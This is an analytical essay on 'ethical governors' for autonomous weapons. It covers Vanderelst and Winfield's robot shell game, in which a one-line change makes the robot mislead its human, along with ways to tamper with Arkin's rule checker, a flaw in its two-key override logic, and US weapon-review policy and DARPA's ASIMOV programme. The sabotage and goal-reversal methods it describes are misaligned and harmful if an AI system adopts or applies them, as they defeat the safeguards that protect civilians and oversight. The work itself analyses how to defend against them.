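Vanderelst and Winfield used a robot version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball, to show how easily someone could misuse an outcome simulator. Two places on the floor served as buttons, one right and one wrong. Only the helper, a NAO robot with an Ethical Layer, had information about which was right. Another NAO played the human. The helper could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button. For each option, it predicted where both robots would end up, assuming the human would go where it pointed.

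The program scored each robot's final position by its distance from the wrong button. One line determined how those scores counted.

| Version | What the program maximised | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The human's score | Pointed to the right button if the human headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own score | Went to the right button itself, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | The human's score with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button if the human headed for the right one |

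The aggressive robot gained nothing from this. If the human was already heading for the wrong button, the robot stood still. Vanderelst and Winfield show only a few runs of each version, but these are enough to establish that the change works.

The robot needs the same forecasts to help people as to harm them, so a better model of people makes it more dangerous if its goal is reversed. If a weapon's simulator can find the release point that kills the fewest civilians, it could also find the one that kills the most.

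Vanderelst and Winfield consider making a robot connect to a secure server that checks its ethical rules and disables it if the check fails. They doubt that this would stop determined designers or hackers. An enemy could also disable a weapon by jamming the connection. Checking the rules before take-off would avoid this problem, but the army that owns the weapon would probably also run the server.

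### Are rules harder to corrupt?

Rules are just as easy to edit. Marking one of Arkin's constraints as inactive would remove the protection of hospitals.

Without the prohibition, the drone would ignore the hospital, but the edited governor, unlike the reversed simulator, would not direct it to seek the hospital out. A saboteur who wanted the drone to attack hospitals would also have to add an obligation to do so. The obligation and the prohibition belong in separate memories, so the saboteur would have to get into both, including the one protected by the two-key procedure.

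This protects the rules but not the program that reads them, and changing one line of that program can reverse a rule checker too. Arkin's governor lets a drone fire only if the attack does not break a prohibition and also satisfies an obligation. If someone deleted the "not", the drone would fire only when an attack broke a prohibition and satisfied an obligation.

In both designs, an inspector could compare a digital fingerprint of the code and rules with that of the approved version before each flight. Any edit would change the fingerprint, so the check would detect tampering by an outsider or by a unit that had loosened its own rules, but not bad rules that a government had approved.

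### Two keys and an override

Arkin's design also lets people overrule the governor. To make the drone fire against the governor's decision, two authorised people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, must each send a valid message, in the right order, from outside the vehicle. The operator first sees every constraint that the shot would violate and has to tick each one. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. A single person can stop a shot without giving an explanation.

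Arkin and colleagues include the override because the philosopher Michael Walzer accepts that leaders may break the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". They want a person, never the robot, to make that decision. But they do not generally recommend using the override, and add that "it may be wise to omit it entirely". Without it, an operator could only make the drone fire less.

Requiring two keys protects well against one careless or malicious person, but less well when one keyholder gives orders to the other. A military lawyer outside the unit would be a more independent second keyholder. The override would also be easier to justify if it applied only to rules that are stricter than the law, such as the landmark constraint. The shot at the family's car would be unlawful however many keyholders approved it.

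The printed logic of the override has a flaw. It uses a single switch that reverses whatever the governor has decided.

| Governor's decision | Override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Can fire |
| Fire | Off | Can fire |
| Fire | On | Cannot fire |

Suppose the governor permits a strike and the operator turns the override on to stop it. A moment later an ambulance drives up, and the governor changes its own decision to "do not fire". If the override is still on, the result becomes "can fire", although both the operator and the governor wanted to stop. A finished system would presumably reset the switch, but it would be safer to have separate controls. If G is the governor's permission, K a valid two-key order and S the operator's stop command, the drone could fire only if

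(G ∨ K) ∧ ¬S

is true. A stop command would then always win.

### Who answers for the mission?

The responsibility advisor is meant to ensure that a named person has accepted the rules before the drone takes off. The operator logs in with a military ID and the date of their last training, then picks a mission that a commander has approved. The operator clicks to accept each obligation to fire after the program displays it with related cases from the news. The program then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator types their name to finish.

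An operator therefore reads every reason to fire before each mission. If nothing has changed since training, the operator may not see any of the reasons not to fire, although it would be easy to show both.

Arkin and colleagues tried the program on two missions, with an experimenter playing a new user. One was the funeral in the cemetery, and the other came from a video of a helicopter crew who shot three men and was then told to kill the one who was only wounded. The program displayed the relevant rules both times. These trials did not test whether operators read the rules or break fewer laws afterwards, which the group planned to study separately.

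The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it would be unjust to blame a commander for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous robot. Arkin and colleagues reply that the problem can be solved if people explicitly accept responsibility at every stage. This reply is convincing when an operator signs to accept responsibility for a rule to attack every convoy in an area full of refugees. It is weaker when the perception system makes a previously unseen kind of error, such as mistaking an ambulance for a troop carrier, because signing gave the operator no way to prevent it.

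### How would a governor get approved today?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the treaty but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A governor complicates such a review because its behaviour can change after approval. Lawyers could examine Arkin's program and its long-term memory once, but somebody would have to check the rules of engagement for every mission. If the governor simulates outcomes, a new model of how civilians move could change the drone's decisions without any change to its rules.

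The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and most recently updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that it does not make clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

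Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, according to an official DoD ManTech account. The 2023 version added a flowchart to guide these decisions, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic noted at the time that senior officials could waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", and that the review had apparently never been used. Without a known case, it is hard to tell how strictly officials would examine a governor.

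*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security described the update as still pending.

CSIS wants the new version to cover both the drones and the software that assigns targets to many of them. That software would need a governor too, because a separate governor on each drone cannot limit the total harm.

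The 2023 directive does not require either type of ethical governor, and no army is publicly known to have fielded one. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine, but mentions no component that reviews the legality or predicted consequences of each proposed strike. It also states that nobody has fielded a drone that carries out a whole mission autonomously, though it considers Russia's V2U the closest and elsewhere calls Russia's systems "fully autonomous". Armies keep weapon software secret, so a governor could exist without public evidence, but a secret governor would give outsiders no reason to trust the weapon.

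### Measuring ethical readiness

Even a willing official would have no accepted test to apply. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to develop one through a programme called ASIMOV, for which it has announced seven contracts (DARPA, 2024). The recipients include Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, which is working with Arizona State University (UNSW, 2025). The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it, using software that generates many variations of a scenario. It does not build weapons or governors. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* compares the intended result to the widely used scale of technology readiness levels and gives the programme's length as 24 months.

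Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, admitted at the start that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". A paper by Akay and colleagues at the University of New South Wales, who had US defence funding, shows why. It proposes testing a digital copy of a weapon in many generated situations, but the method first needs good measures of each ethical concern, and the paper leaves measuring proportionality to future work. In its invented example, the weapon's target labels have a precision of 85%, so about 15 of every 100 things it labels as targets are something else, and a high score for ethical reasoning would not correct those errors.

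Generated scenarios help supply enough test cases. Suppose an army wants to be 95% confident that a governor permits fewer than one in 1,000 unlawful attacks. It would need to test about 3,000 unlawful proposals, and the governor would have to block every one. A simulator can produce 3,000 cases in an afternoon, but the calculation holds only if they resemble the attacks the weapon will propose in use. If the scenario software never puts patients in an unmarked warehouse, a perfect result doesn't show whether the governor would block an attack on such a building.

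DARPA calls adherence to the commander's intent a key part of ASIMOV. This requirement makes sense for most military software, but a governor sometimes has to refuse what a commander wants. If the benchmark counted every refusal as a failure to follow intent, a governor that blocked an unlawful order would score worse than one that allowed it.
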